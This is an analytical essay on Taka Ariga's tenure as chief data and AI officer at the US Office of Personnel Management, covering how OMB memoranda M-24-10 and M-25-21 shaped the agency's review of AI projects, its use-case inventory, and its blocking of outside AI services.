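# Taka Ariga at OPM: Federal AI Governance under OMB Memorandum M-24-10

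## Ariga's move to OPM and the federal rules he worked under

Taka Ariga is a data scientist who held senior posts at two United States government agencies between 2019 and 2025. He worked first at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, where he was lead author of a 2021 framework for holding AI systems to account. In September 2024 he moved to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy and runs hiring and benefits systems for the civil service. There he was chief data officer (CDO), responsible for how the agency managed, shared and checked its data. He also became chief AI officer (CAIO), responsible for its use of AI. For most of his time at OPM, the main rules on that use came from M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management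 instructions to agencies.

### Posts and titles

Ariga studied engineering at Johns Hopkins University, though he said in a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Orchestrating Public Sector AI with Taka Ariga*, that he spent most of his time there practising the cello. He began his career at a consulting firm, working on financial analytics for the Pentagon, and later held executive positions at Deloitte, Ernst & Young and Booz Allen Hamilton, according to his GAO staff biography, *Taka Ariga*. GAO introduced him as its first chief data scientist and director of its Innovation Lab in a post of 29 October 2019, *Our Innovation Lab*. He stayed at GAO for about five years.

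Ariga started at OPM on Monday 9 September 2024, according to a report the next day by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He succeeded Ted Kaouk, who had left for another agency in December 2023. MeriTalk noted that when OPM advertised the vacancy in January, it stated that the new CDO would also serve as CAIO and "responsible AI official". The advertised job therefore included the AI role, although early notices, such as CDO Magazine's *Taka Ariga Named CDO at US Office of Personnel Management* (2024), announced him only as CDO.

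Sources differ on Ariga's later titles. An undated interview page, GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Navigates AI Governance Through People*, lists him as CDO, acting CAIO and director of enterprise data and AI. OrangeSlices AI's *OPM names Taka Ariga Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, an undated trade notice, lists him as CAIO without "acting". Descriptions from after his departure, including GovCIO Media & Research's *Taka Ariga's Take on Scaling AI After Public Service*, also omit the word. He was probably acting CAIO first and full CAIO later, but this is an inference, since biographies of former officials can easily drop "acting" from a title.

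The date he left OPM is also approximate. The host of *Taka Ariga on Using AI to Combat Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, a podcast episode recorded in March 2026 by the Data Foundation, a nonpartisan think tank, said that he served through the first few months of the second Trump administration, which began on 20 January 2025. *Taka Ariga* (2025), the Data Foundation's profile of him as a senior fellow, had been published by 9 June 2025 and described him as the founder of Sol Imagination, an AI advisory company. He therefore spent at most nine months at OPM.

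Few officials were both CDO and CAIO when Ariga started. The Data Foundation host cited a survey by the foundation and Deloitte in which 13% of federal CDOs also served as their agency's CAIO in 2024, rising to 30% in 2025.

### Why he moved

Ariga explained both moves in the same podcast. By 2019 he was losing patience with government contracting, where he worked on only part of each problem and faced what he called a treadmill of utilization and revenue targets. GAO approached him through an outside recruiter. He had worked with auditors, knew how sceptical they can be, and wondered whether the Innovation Lab would be more than a slogan. He said GAO's leaders won him over because they wanted the agency to build AI itself, so that its auditors could judge other agencies' systems from experience. They also gave him people, money and space. One idea was to use drones to observe forestry management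 or disaster preparedness directly, so that GAO would depend less on what the audited agency chose to provide.

OPM attracted Ariga because it had begun a large modernization effort and wanted to base its work for the federal workforce on data and evidence. Ariga said he had come to think that the people behind a technology matter more than the technology, and OPM's business is people. He called leaving GAO a "heartbroken" decision.

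Ariga offered these recollections well after both moves, to an organisation where he is a fellow. His remarks on arriving at OPM are compatible with them but more modest. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New OPM CDO Taka Ariga Shares Approach to Human Capital, AI*, he said that OPM's personnel mission was new to him, that much of the modernization was already under way, and that he would have to adapt to a different institution.

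### The GAO framework

The best-known product of his GAO years is *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (GAO-21-519SP). GAO released it on 30 June 2021, after a forum on AI oversight with experts from government, industry and nonprofits.

The Government Accountability Office's AI framework has four principles, which the law firm Nixon Peabody quoted for its contractor clients in *The Government Accountability Office's framework for AI use in the government* (2021). Governance covers the processes an organisation uses to manage, operate and oversee its AI. The data principle covers the quality and reliability of the data that go into a system, and whether they represent the cases the system will handle. The performance principle requires an organisation to show that the results serve the programme's aims. Monitoring means checking that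 the system stays reliable and relevant over time.

These principles are unsurprising, but Ariga told the technology association AFCEA, in *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, that the GAO report was the first of its kind to turn such aspirations into practices, procedures and questions. GAO sets out key practices under each principle. Each practice comes with questions for the organisation running the AI, auditors and third-party assessors, and with procedures auditors can follow to check the answers.

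Ariga sums up the approach as "trust but verify", a phrase MeriTalk quoted in May 2021, before the framework came out. In 2026 he explained to the Data Foundation that an agency should show how its governance leads to accountability and produce evidence that it has tested its AI for bias: "Don't just tell us that your AI is accountable." He thought this made the framework slightly different from the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

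GAO intended its AI Accountability Framework for federal managers who oversee AI systems and third-party auditors who assess them. Dennis Mayo, a GAO employee, identified both groups in an August 2021 email, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework*, that alerted NIST to the document. A manager can thus use the framework to learn in advance what an auditor will ask. Ariga went from the auditors' side to the managers' when he moved to OPM.

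### From auditor to chief AI officer

An auditor asks another agency for evidence, judges it and reports the findings. In written testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023, Ariga (2023) called robust, independent audits important to achieving the goals that federal guidance had set for responsible AI. But if an audited system causes harm, the agency that runs it is accountable.

A CAIO works inside that agency, has to decide whether a system goes ahead, often with incomplete information, and is responsible for the consequences. When he talked to Pondering AI about commercial AI products, Ariga said that if sensitive data leak, the vendor is not necessarily liable, and the risk falls on "me, first of all, as the chief AI officer", and on the agency.

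The contrast has limits, because GAO's Innovation Lab also built AI tools for GAO's own staff. Ariga had run AI projects before, but not under OMB's rules. GAO belongs to the legislative branch (its AI strategy, GAO (2026), refers to "other legislative branch agencies"), and M-24-10 does not bind it because the statutory definition of "agency" that OMB used for the memorandum expressly excludes GAO.

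### What M-24-10 required

Shalanda Young, then the director of OMB, signed M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. Its full title is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum rested on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and on two statutes, the Advancing American AI Act and the AI in Government Act of 2020. It covered new and existing AI that agencies built, bought or used, including even the simplest machine-learning models. It excluded software that only follows rules written by people, and AI in national security systems.

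Ariga joined OPM partway through the memorandum's timetable. The memorandum sets the October and December deadlines in the table below as calendar dates, and the other three as 60, 180 and 365 days after its signing. All of them applied to large agencies such as OPM.

| Date | What an agency had to do | Ariga's first day at OPM |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 | Name a CAIO and convene an AI governance board | 105 days later |
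| 24 September 2024 | Publish a compliance plan | 15 days earlier |
| Before 15 October 2024 | Ask OMB for any extension | 5 weeks earlier |
| 1 December 2024 | Apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI | 12 weeks earlier |
| 28 March 2025 | Publish an AI strategy | 200 days earlier |

He can have had little time to shape the compliance plan, which OPM, as he recalls, was still developing when he joined.

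Young gave CAIOs primary responsibility, on behalf of the agency head, for carrying out the memorandum. At a large agency, the post had to be at the level of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career management, or equivalent. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its CDO, if that person had significant expertise in AI. The CAIO's 21 listed duties included promoting AI, removing barriers to its use and advocating for its benefits, while also assessing its risks and keeping non-compliant systems out of use.

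The governance board partly addressed this by involving other officials. The agency's deputy head had to chair it, with the CAIO as vice chair, and neither could delegate the role. Members had to include the senior officials for privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity, law, procurement, budget and human capital, among others. The board had to meet at least twice a year, which is not often enough to review individual projects, so an agency needed another body for that.

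Each agency had to explain to OMB and the public, in a compliance plan, how it would meet the terms of M-24-10. An agency that neither used nor expected to use AI could publish a statement to that effect instead. Agencies were to issue new plans every two years until 2036.

The inventory listed the agency's AI use cases, each being one application of AI to one task. Agencies had to update it at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list their use cases individually. From 2024, the inventory also had to show which uses fell into the two risk categories below and how the agency was managing the risks.

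M-24-10 defined two risk categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a particular person or organisation that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; their equal opportunities, such as access to employment; or their access to critical government services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

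Young added lists of purposes that OMB presumed to fall into one category or the other. Several describe OPM's ordinary business: pre-employment screening, hiring and termination, pay and promotion, and eligibility for government benefits. The test for the presumption was also looser than the definition, because the AI only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. A tool that sorts job applications before a hiring manager reads all of them probably influences who gets the job, so the presumption applies, but whether its output is a principal basis for the choice is debatable. The CAIO settled such disputes. He could declare that a system did not meet the definition, but only with a documented risk assessment of that system in its context. He could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

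Under the minimum practices, an agency had to do three things before using a system in either category. It had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. It also had to test the system under conditions as close as possible to real use. Then someone with no direct part in developing the system, who could be the CAIO, had to review the paperwork and decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. This reviewer was less independent than GAO because they worked for the agency that wanted the system.

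Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, and people had to review it at least once a year and after any significant change. The agency also had to deal with new risks, train the staff who operated the system, keep human oversight of consequential decisions and describe the system publicly in plain language.

Agencies had six further duties for rights-impacting AI. They had to look for unequal performance across demographic groups and correct it, consult the people affected, and keep monitoring for discrimination after launch. They also had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, they had to let those people appeal to a human and let the public opt out of the AI.

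**Extensions and waivers.** An agency that could not comply in time could ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to one year for a particular use. The CAIO could grant a waiver himself if he found in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Here too he could not delegate the decision and had to notify OMB within 30 days. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allowed.

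*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) treats the "unacceptable impediment" ground as a loosening introduced by the Trump administration's replacement memorandum. This seems to be a mistake, because the phrase already appears in Young's memorandum. CAIOs could set a safeguard aside on operational grounds throughout Ariga's time at OPM.

Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI mandates and found that nearly half of agencies had not published their required inventories. Members of the public could not use M-24-10 to force agencies to comply, because Young wrote that it created no rights for them.

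### The change of administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. M-24-10 stayed in force for ten more weeks, until 3 April, when Vought, the new OMB director, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Ariga thus worked under M-24-10 for less than seven months. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that much of the structure survived the change, including agencies' chief AI officers and inventories.

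## How OPM reviewed an AI project under M-24-10

The compliance plan that accompanied OPM's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* dates from September 2024, the month Ariga joined the agency. The plan explains how OPM would take an AI project from first idea to retirement and who could stop it. Parts of the plan are in the future tense, so it is better evidence of what OPM intended than of what its staff did.

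### The reviewers

OPM had two review bodies. The senior one was the AI Governance Board that M-24-10 required, chaired by the deputy director. Below it sat the CAIO Advisory Group, in which the CAIO chaired a mix of technical, legal, privacy and policy staff. The Advisory Group looked at each project first. (Ariga remembers a group that met every two weeks and could block projects, and it was probably this one.)

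Both bodies worked from the AI Impact Analysis. In each phase, the program office (the part of OPM that wanted the AI) filled in more sections of this document to show that the project was ready for the next phase. The CAIO, the Advisory Group and the board were responsible for reviewing those sections and checking that the project followed the minimum practices. M-24-10 only required agencies to finish an impact assessment before using a system, but OPM started its analysis earlier, when a design is easier to change or abandon.

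A three-member subgroup recommended whether a project was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. OPM also planned to revisit that determination routinely for every project. This is sensible because a tool can move into a stricter category without any change to its software. For example, a program that summarises job applications has little effect on who gets hired if the manager reads every application, but it largely determines who gets hired if the manager starts reading only the summaries.

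### The five phases

OPM divided the life of a project into opportunity evaluation, research and development, pilot, production, and decommissioning. At each gate, the program office submitted its evidence, and the project could advance only if the reviewers were satisfied.

OPM also required staff to document a new AI system's AI functions in a security impact assessment and in its authorization to operate (ATO), the formal approval that a federal information system needs before it runs. A project needed both governance approval and a completed release process to go live. Tying AI review to the ATO let reviewers enforce it through a process that the agency's IT staff already understood. In September 2024, OPM was still integrating its testing, independent audits and continuous monitoring into the security process.

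Systems in use were subject to an annual review. If OPM found one non-compliant, it would stop the system immediately and suspend any ATO before carrying out a full review and drawing up a plan to fix the problem. This put the burden on the program office to get its system restored.

The CAIO could waive a minimum practice, but OPM reported that no project had needed a waiver. This is little evidence of how strict the agency was, since the minimum practices did not take effect until 1 December 2024. OPM had also not yet written its criteria for limiting the risks of a waiver.

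### Getting onto the inventory

According to *AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025), OPM adds AI use cases to its inventory once they reach the pilot phase. (Perryn Ashmore was acting chief information officer and acting CAIO after Ariga left.) Ideas and early prototypes can therefore be left out, although the 2020 executive order that established the inventories covers planned uses as well as current ones.

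M-24-10 also let an agency omit a use case, even one already in operation, from its inventory if listing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. The agency still had to account for the use case in aggregate, and OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required separate metrics on uses that agencies did not list individually.

An inventory that relies on offices to report their own projects will miss some. OPM's safeguard was to alert its Security Operations Center, which watches the agency's systems for threats, when someone deployed new AI. If the system was not in the inventory, OPM would flag it for review. Ashmore kept this arrangement in 2025. It would catch a system an office deployed without telling the reviewers, but a list of deployed systems helps less when an employee opens a public chatbot in a browser.

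### Illustration: a tool that ranks job applicants

Ariga told Pondering AI that OPM was trying to develop AI to streamline federal hiring. He thought the agency might have to build it because no commercial product existed, and he wanted other agencies to be able to reuse it. He did not describe what the software would do. The tool below is invented, and the details of its review are a guess at how OPM's process and M-24-10's safeguards would have applied.

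Suppose an OPM office wants software that reads the applications for a vacancy and ranks them for the hiring manager.

**Opportunity evaluation.** The office explains in the AI Impact Analysis how long screening takes now and why AI would work better than, say, clearer screening questions. If it cannot, the Advisory Group has good reason to stop the project at this stage. The subgroup almost certainly recommends the rights-impacting category, because M-24-10 presumes that pre-employment screening belongs there. The office may object that the manager will still make the choice, but only the CAIO can accept that objection.

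**Research and development.** The office trains a model on past applications and the managers' decisions. If those managers favoured graduates of certain universities, the model will probably learn to do the same. Reviewers ask for a comparison of rankings across demographic groups. They also ask for proof that the tool complies with veterans' preference, the legal advantage that eligible veterans have in federal hiring. The project stays in this phase while any gap between groups remains unexplained.

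In the pilot, the tool ranks real applicants for a few vacancies, so the office needs to have its impact assessment, realistic testing and independent review in place before the pilot starts. The use case also goes into the inventory. If the pilot shows that managers open only the top ten applications, the human oversight described in the paperwork barely exists, and the reviewers should hold the tool back until the office fixes that.

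**Production.** The office completes the security assessment, obtains the ATO and releases the tool more widely. The annual review might show that applicants have started writing their résumés with chatbots and high scores no longer predict much. If the office has also stopped monitoring for discrimination, the system is non-compliant and OPM shuts it down immediately.

**Decommissioning.** OPM withdraws the tool and updates the inventory. It should keep the records because a rejected applicant may still be challenging a decision that the ranking influenced.

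### One official in several roles

OPM's CAIO, who approved AI projects, formally reported to its CDO. Ariga held both posts, so during his tenure no separate CDO supervised him. Combining the posts has practical advantages, because many questions about an AI system are questions about its data, but it left the deputy director and the rest of the board as the nearest real check on him.

The other difficulty is that M-24-10 gave the CAIO both the job of promoting AI and the power to waive the memo's safeguards. An official whose success depends on getting AI into use has a reason to judge a safeguard impractical and waive it. At OPM, the CAIO also chaired the first review group and was second in rank on the board.

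The arrangement can be defended, because someone responsible only for preventing harm has little reason to consider the drawbacks of delay. A CAIO also had to justify each waiver in writing, notify OMB and usually publish a summary, though these checks mostly applied after the waiver was granted. Requiring the board to agree to a waiver would have been a stronger protection, and OPM adopted roughly that rule a year later.

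### What survived in 2025

M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single "high-impact" category. The main test is still whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. According to Langevin, the safeguards changed more. Agencies no longer have to offer people a way to opt out, and requirements to document potential effects on civil rights and offer appeals replaced the explicit duty to look for and reduce discrimination. Pilots can be exempt from the full requirements if they are small and short, the CAIO approves and tracks them, and participants can opt in or out where possible.

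OPM's response, Ashmore's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), broadly keeps the 2024 process but moves authority from the CAIO to the board.

| | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board chair | Deputy director | Director |
| Vice chair | CAIO | Chief information officer, who is also CAIO |
| Group below the board | CAIO Advisory Group | None named |
| Phases | Opportunity evaluation, research and development, pilot, production, decommissioning | Sandbox, development, pilot, production, decommissioning |
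| Stricter risk category | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Choice of category | Three-member subgroup recommends | Board decides |
| Waivers | CAIO | Board |
| Non-compliant system | OPM "will terminate its use" | Board "may suspend its ATO" |

The last three phases are unchanged. The first is now a sandbox for experimenting, replacing opportunity evaluation, which was used to decide whether a project was worth starting. Program offices still submit an impact assessment, and systems still need a security assessment and an ATO. Ashmore also lists a privacy threshold assessment and a model card (a short description of a model and its limits) as required documents.

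The board meets at least quarterly and approves each project's move to the next phase. If it meets only quarterly, a project that just misses a meeting could wait nearly three months for approval. The Advisory Group would have been useful here, and it may still exist informally.

Overlapping roles are still a problem, though in a different form. The CAIO no longer decides waivers alone, which is an improvement. But the CAIO is now also the chief information officer, whose office builds the AI infrastructure, hands out the chatbots and manages the inventory. The same person therefore oversees OPM's AI and is responsible for supplying much of it.

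Ashmore's strategy describes OPM's work as aligned with Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked eight months earlier. This could be a slip or text left over from a draft written in Ariga's time.

### Ranking applicants under the new rules

OPM now encourages agencies to use AI throughout hiring. Its director, Kupor, set out the terms on 27 August 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), arguing that agencies may be sacrificing efficiency and quality by failing to adopt it. In a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) likewise focused on the uses that OPM thinks are probably not high-impact.

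The hypothetical ranking tool is one of the harder cases. Kupor accepts that AI used to rate, rank or score candidates is presumed to be high-impact. In OPM's view, the presumption typically no longer applies if an authorized official reviews the whole application package and can justify the result from the underlying record. Each score must also be traceable to the applicant's own answers and to the crediting plan, the scoring scheme the agency adopted for the job. If nobody can review how the AI reached a score, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact even when a human certifies the result.

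A tool that awards points for each listed requirement and shows the passage that earned them might pass. The model in the illustration probably would not, because its scores reflect patterns it learned from managers' past choices rather than the elements of a crediting plan.

I think this test has a practical problem, because a ranking tool saves the most time when officials do not have to read every application closely, but the lighter rules apply only when an official reviews the package and reaches an independent judgement. Kupor allows officials to check how a score came about "in summary form", which helps a little, but an agency that wants both the full time saving and the lighter rules will still be tempted to describe a quick approval as an independent review. Kupor anticipates this for résumé screening and treats the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output.

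M-24-10 required the CAIO personally to determine that a presumed system fell outside the definition. M-25-21, as Kupor quotes it, instead has an "appropriate agency official" document the determination and notify the CAIO. At OPM, Ashmore's plan gives the formal decision to the board. The August memorandum is OPM's interpretation, written in consultation with OMB, and other agencies remain responsible for their own determinations.

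OPM's own hiring AI seems to be at a less contentious stage. FedScoop reported on USA Class, a tool for writing position descriptions. OPM's *Hiring is Hard* explains that a hiring manager answers plain-language questions about the job, the software drafts a description, and a classification specialist finalises it. Starr promises better search and plainer job descriptions on OPM's hiring sites, but does not mention ranking applicants. It is unclear whether any of this came from the project Ariga described.

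### The inventory totals

Ariga gave Pondering AI three government-wide totals from memory: fewer than 1,000 use cases in the first inventory, about 1,300 the next year, and about 1,700 in the most recent one. The first and last are reasonable, since FedScoop reported 710 uses in the consolidated list for 2023 and 1,757 in the list that the White House released in December 2024. But those lists cover consecutive years, so no annual total between them could be his 1,300.

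His figure of 1,700 was also out of date, as late submissions had raised the 2024 total to 2,133 by 23 January 2025. The mistake is understandable, since the CIO Council's *AI in Action* publicised a total of more than 1,700 that same month.

| Inventory | Agencies | Use cases | In the stricter risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 |
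| 2025 | 41 or 56 | 3,611 | 445 |

The first two rows come from successive versions of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), the second preserved in a later copy of OMB's page. For 2025, GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings counts 41. GovExec also reports 105% growth, but it measures from the incomplete count of 1,757 use cases. The increase from the later count of 2,133 is 69%.

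Part of the rise since 2023 probably reflects better reporting, because GAO had told fifteen agencies to update their early inventories to include required information. However, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report common off-the-shelf uses in bulk, which keeps many of them out of the 3,611 and so understates the growth. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, lists 1,040 uses as deployed and 314 as retired, with most of the rest in pilots or earlier stages.

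According to the same register, agencies reported a completed independent review for 37 of the 445 high-impact systems and an established appeal process for 16. They left the inventory's safeguard fields blank for about 70% of the systems, which could mean that they had not done the work or only that they had not reported it. OPM is missing from the register's table of agencies with high-impact systems. It probably reported none, but the table includes only 443 of the 445 systems.

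OPM's public inventory is harder to compare with the others. In March 2026 the agency removed Anthropic's Claude from it after President Trump banned the company's products across the government, according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*. OPM added xAI's chatbot Grok, which was already in production, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which was still in a sandbox. Claude had also been in a sandbox, so OPM was disclosing some tools earlier than its pilot-phase rule required. The update also added Google Maps, Waze and the Apple iPhone.

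OPM labelled Grok and Codex "low-impact" and some other systems "medium-impact", although M-25-21 defines neither term. A reader cannot tell from these labels whether OPM considered and rejected the high-impact presumption or never thought it applied. An OPM spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency planned to change the format and the risk labels.

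## How Ariga ran AI oversight and what he carried over from GAO

OPM's documents set out the gates and forms. Ariga himself is the main source for how the oversight worked day to day. He described it to Pondering AI in February 2026, at least eight months after he left the agency.

### A smaller group that met more often

Ariga complained mainly that ordinary agency governance gives AI too little time. He described senior officials meeting for an hour once a month to go through every risk the agency faces, with five minutes at most for AI, or about an hour a year for all of the agency's AI projects. Most people in the room also don't work on AI, so they can't do much with that time. He was describing a common pattern and did not say whether OPM's own risk meeting ran exactly like this.

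Ariga and his colleagues set up an offshoot that met every two weeks. They followed a version of the "two-pizza rule", a technology-industry practice of keeping a group small enough for two pizzas to feed. Ariga wanted it to include lawyers, procurement staff, and data and technology specialists, and probably a union representative if a project would affect employees.

The group could make decisions, which Ariga considered essential. When members saw a risk, they asked the product owner (the person responsible for the tool) to make changes. If a team had skipped an evaluation, the group told it that the project could not go forward without one. Members sometimes decided on incomplete information, which Ariga preferred to letting developers finish a tool and then discover they had to go back to an early step.

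If this was the CAIO Advisory Group, it could refuse a project within two weeks but could not approve a pilot on its own. In its compliance plan, OPM (2024) also required the AI Governance Board to approve any project before its pilot. The board might meet only twice a year, so approval might take months. Ariga did not discuss the board's approval or name a project that the group blocked. Even if the group began on his first day, it could have met only about 20 times before he left.

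### The 55 outside services

The decision Ariga described in most detail was to block AI tools that employees had started using on their own. When he arrived, he knew that people at OPM used commercial services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, but not how many. He and the agency's IT staff ran a perimeter scan, which examines traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and found 55 AI services in use. Ariga called this a shocking and "almost unmanageable" number, and OPM shut off access to all 55.

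OPM's rules had left room for this. The agency had issued guidance on generative AI for the whole federal workforce, but in September 2024 it was still writing the guidance for its own employees. Its cybersecurity policy required the board's approval for AI in an OPM system, and a dashboard tracked AI in the agency's cloud environment, but neither obviously covered public chatbots.

Ariga's reason for the shutdown was that an agency cannot take back non-public information after sharing it. An employee might ask a chatbot to rewrite an unpublished policy or summarise a colleague's performance evaluation. The vendor may promise to protect the text, but Ariga did not want OPM's reputation to depend on contract terms.

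As an alternative, OPM quickly set up general chatbots inside its own network, where employees could keep experimenting and teams could keep developing their projects. Ariga gave the Data Foundation much the same account a month later, without the number of services. He described a "safe space" behind a boundary so hardened that information could not leak even by accident.

That is too strong, because blocking websites on an office network doesn't stop employees from using AI on their own phones. Ariga told Pondering AI about a "speakeasy" style of AI use, in which people privately showed him what they had on their phones. He did not say whether this happened at OPM, but blocking 55 services at once could easily encourage it.

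Ariga admitted that the decision "did not make a lot of friends for me". Its practical effects are harder to judge. The figure of 55 is a count of services, so it is unclear how many employees lost a tool they relied on, or whether anyone had uploaded sensitive information. Ariga also did not say how long people waited for the internal chatbots or how well those worked.

Closing everything fits poorly with Executive Order 14110, which was in force until January 2025. In it, President Biden discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI. He wanted them to restrict particular services after specific risk assessments, and to give staff secure tools for experiments and low-risk tasks. The internal chatbots fit that advice well, but the shutdown fits it only if someone assessed the services individually, which Ariga did not mention. Closing the services before reviewing them was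 probably still right, because OPM could reopen a service after a review but could not retrieve data that leaked during one.

The date of the shutdown is also uncertain. Ariga placed it soon after he joined, while OPM was still developing its September 2024 compliance plan. But according to that plan, OPM's chief information officer was the acting CAIO and the agency had not yet hired a full-time one. Either the shutdown happened somewhat later than in Ariga's account, or he was not yet CAIO and the decision formally belonged at least partly to someone else.

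### Delay and rework

Ariga argues that good governance speeds up innovation, because early checks save developers from rework and from technical debt, the shortcuts that somebody has to fix later. He partly accepts the usual objection that this kind of oversight slows innovation. In a podcast summarised in EIN Presswire's *Taka Ariga Says Government Must Reimagine AI, Not Just Automate Old Systems* (2026), he criticised traditional approval systems for moving too slowly for AI development.

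Whether review saves time overall depends on how often it catches a problem. Suppose it delays each of ten projects by two weeks, or 20 weeks in total. Sparing one team three months of rework would save only about 13 weeks, but sparing two teams would save about 26. This calculation leaves out the value of preventing a leak or an unfair decision, which may matter more than developers' time. Ariga gave no figures for OPM on the delays or the savings.

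His argument is strongest for faults that get harder to fix the longer they go unnoticed, such as building a model on data that the agency may not legally use for that purpose. It is weak for low-risk tools that would have passed anyway. Most employees using a public chatbot were presumably not building anything that would need rework, so the argument also does little to justify the shutdown, which has to be defended as a way to protect data.

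### The Innovation Lab's tests

Ariga said he built his career at GAO on how often he told people no. When someone brought an idea to the Innovation Lab, he wanted to know what problem it would solve, and whether the problem needed AI and justified the added complexity. An AI system can produce false answers and can perform worse as data change, so someone has to keep looking after it.

He also asked how many people would benefit if the project were "magically successful": five, 50, 5,000 or the entire population?

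The lab explored new technology but did not maintain it, so a successful prototype needed a new owner, either the IT department or another office that could sustain it. Ariga thought it was wrong to hand an office an idea and tell it that the idea was now its problem. So as staff built prototypes, they kept asking what it would take to scale a tool and keep it running. They also considered how to give it away to other agencies.

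GAO had good reason to be selective. Ariga recalled a fairly in-depth study that found the agency could bring only one software product, AI or otherwise, into full use. He did not give a period, but he presumably meant one at a time. An agency with that capacity and 40 prototypes is paying for computing on 39 tools it cannot yet deploy. Ariga agreed that staff learn from building prototypes, but he thought having dozens of them was probably "a great example of wasteful spending".

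The test of how many people benefit favours tools that help many people slightly over tools that help a few people a lot. For example, OPM handles disability retirements, where a small number of applicants may have a great deal at stake. An agency that can finish only one product needs a way to compare these two kinds of benefit, which it can't do by counting people alone.

It is unclear how far Ariga used these tests at OPM, because he described them as GAO practice. In the first phase of a project, OPM asked program offices about the AI's purpose, expected benefits and risks, users and data. These questions overlap with his own about the problem and the number of people who would benefit. The plan does not list a question about future ownership, so that is the test he would most likely have had to bring from GAO. He did apply the same reasoning about reach to OPM's hiring project, which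 he thought could also serve state and possibly local governments.

### The four principles at OPM

OPM's practice resembles all four principles of GAO's AI Accountability Framework, though some of the matches are much closer than others.

Of GAO's principles, governance is the closest match to OPM's practice. Under this principle, for example, GAO tells organisations to set clear goals and engage with diverse stakeholders. OPM's mixed Advisory Group and the fortnightly group Ariga described both fit this. Ariga also favoured including a union representative, but neither of OPM's formal bodies had a seat for one, although the agency reported consulting labor organizations.

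OPM's governance bodies had to approve the data developers used to design, train, test and operate an AI system, and the agency adapted its AI board from an existing data governance board. Ariga stressed data reliability, in line with the framework. He told the Data Foundation that a GAO audit does not move forward unless its data are reliable, and asked why algorithms should meet a lower standard. But his best-documented action on data at OPM, the shutdown, was meant to keep information confidential. He gave no example of the group holding back a project because its data were unreliable.

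To assess performance, OPM planned to test projects in a production-like environment during the pilot phase. Ariga recalled that the group held projects back when evaluations were missing, which fits that plan well. He did not mention any test scores or any project that improved because of a review, so evidence of results is lacking.

Part of OPM's monitoring, its dashboard and security alerts, helped the agency find AI systems, whereas GAO's monitoring principle is about whether a known system remains reliable and relevant. OPM's annual reviews were closer to GAO's principle, as was the practice Ariga described from the Innovation Lab, where developers had to work out how to record prompts and responses, collect users' feedback and shut a tool down once it was no longer useful. In September 2024, OPM was still planning comprehensive monitoring across the agency.

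### How much of this was Ariga's doing

These similarities are weak evidence that Ariga carried the framework over to OPM, because M-24-10 already required impact assessments, realistic testing, independent review and monitoring. Many other agencies did the same work. The CIO Council reported that by 16 December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses. Having two AI bodies was not unusual either. The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) describes an AI Program Team and an AI Enablement Working Group.

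OPM had also done much of the design before Ariga arrived. An AI Working Group under the acting CAIO, the senior advisor for technology and the deputy chief of staff led the effort and established the board and the Advisory Group.

Ariga's own comments are the best evidence that he did not simply bring GAO's approach to OPM. When he took the job, he told GovCIO Media & Research that OPM was already developing AI projects with the "team sport mantra" that GAO's framework advocated. He also praised its existing work on verifiable data quality and reliability. These two features most resemble GAO's approach, and both were in place before he arrived. OPM's staff may have learned from GAO's framework without him, since it had been published three years earlier, but their compliance plan does not mention it.

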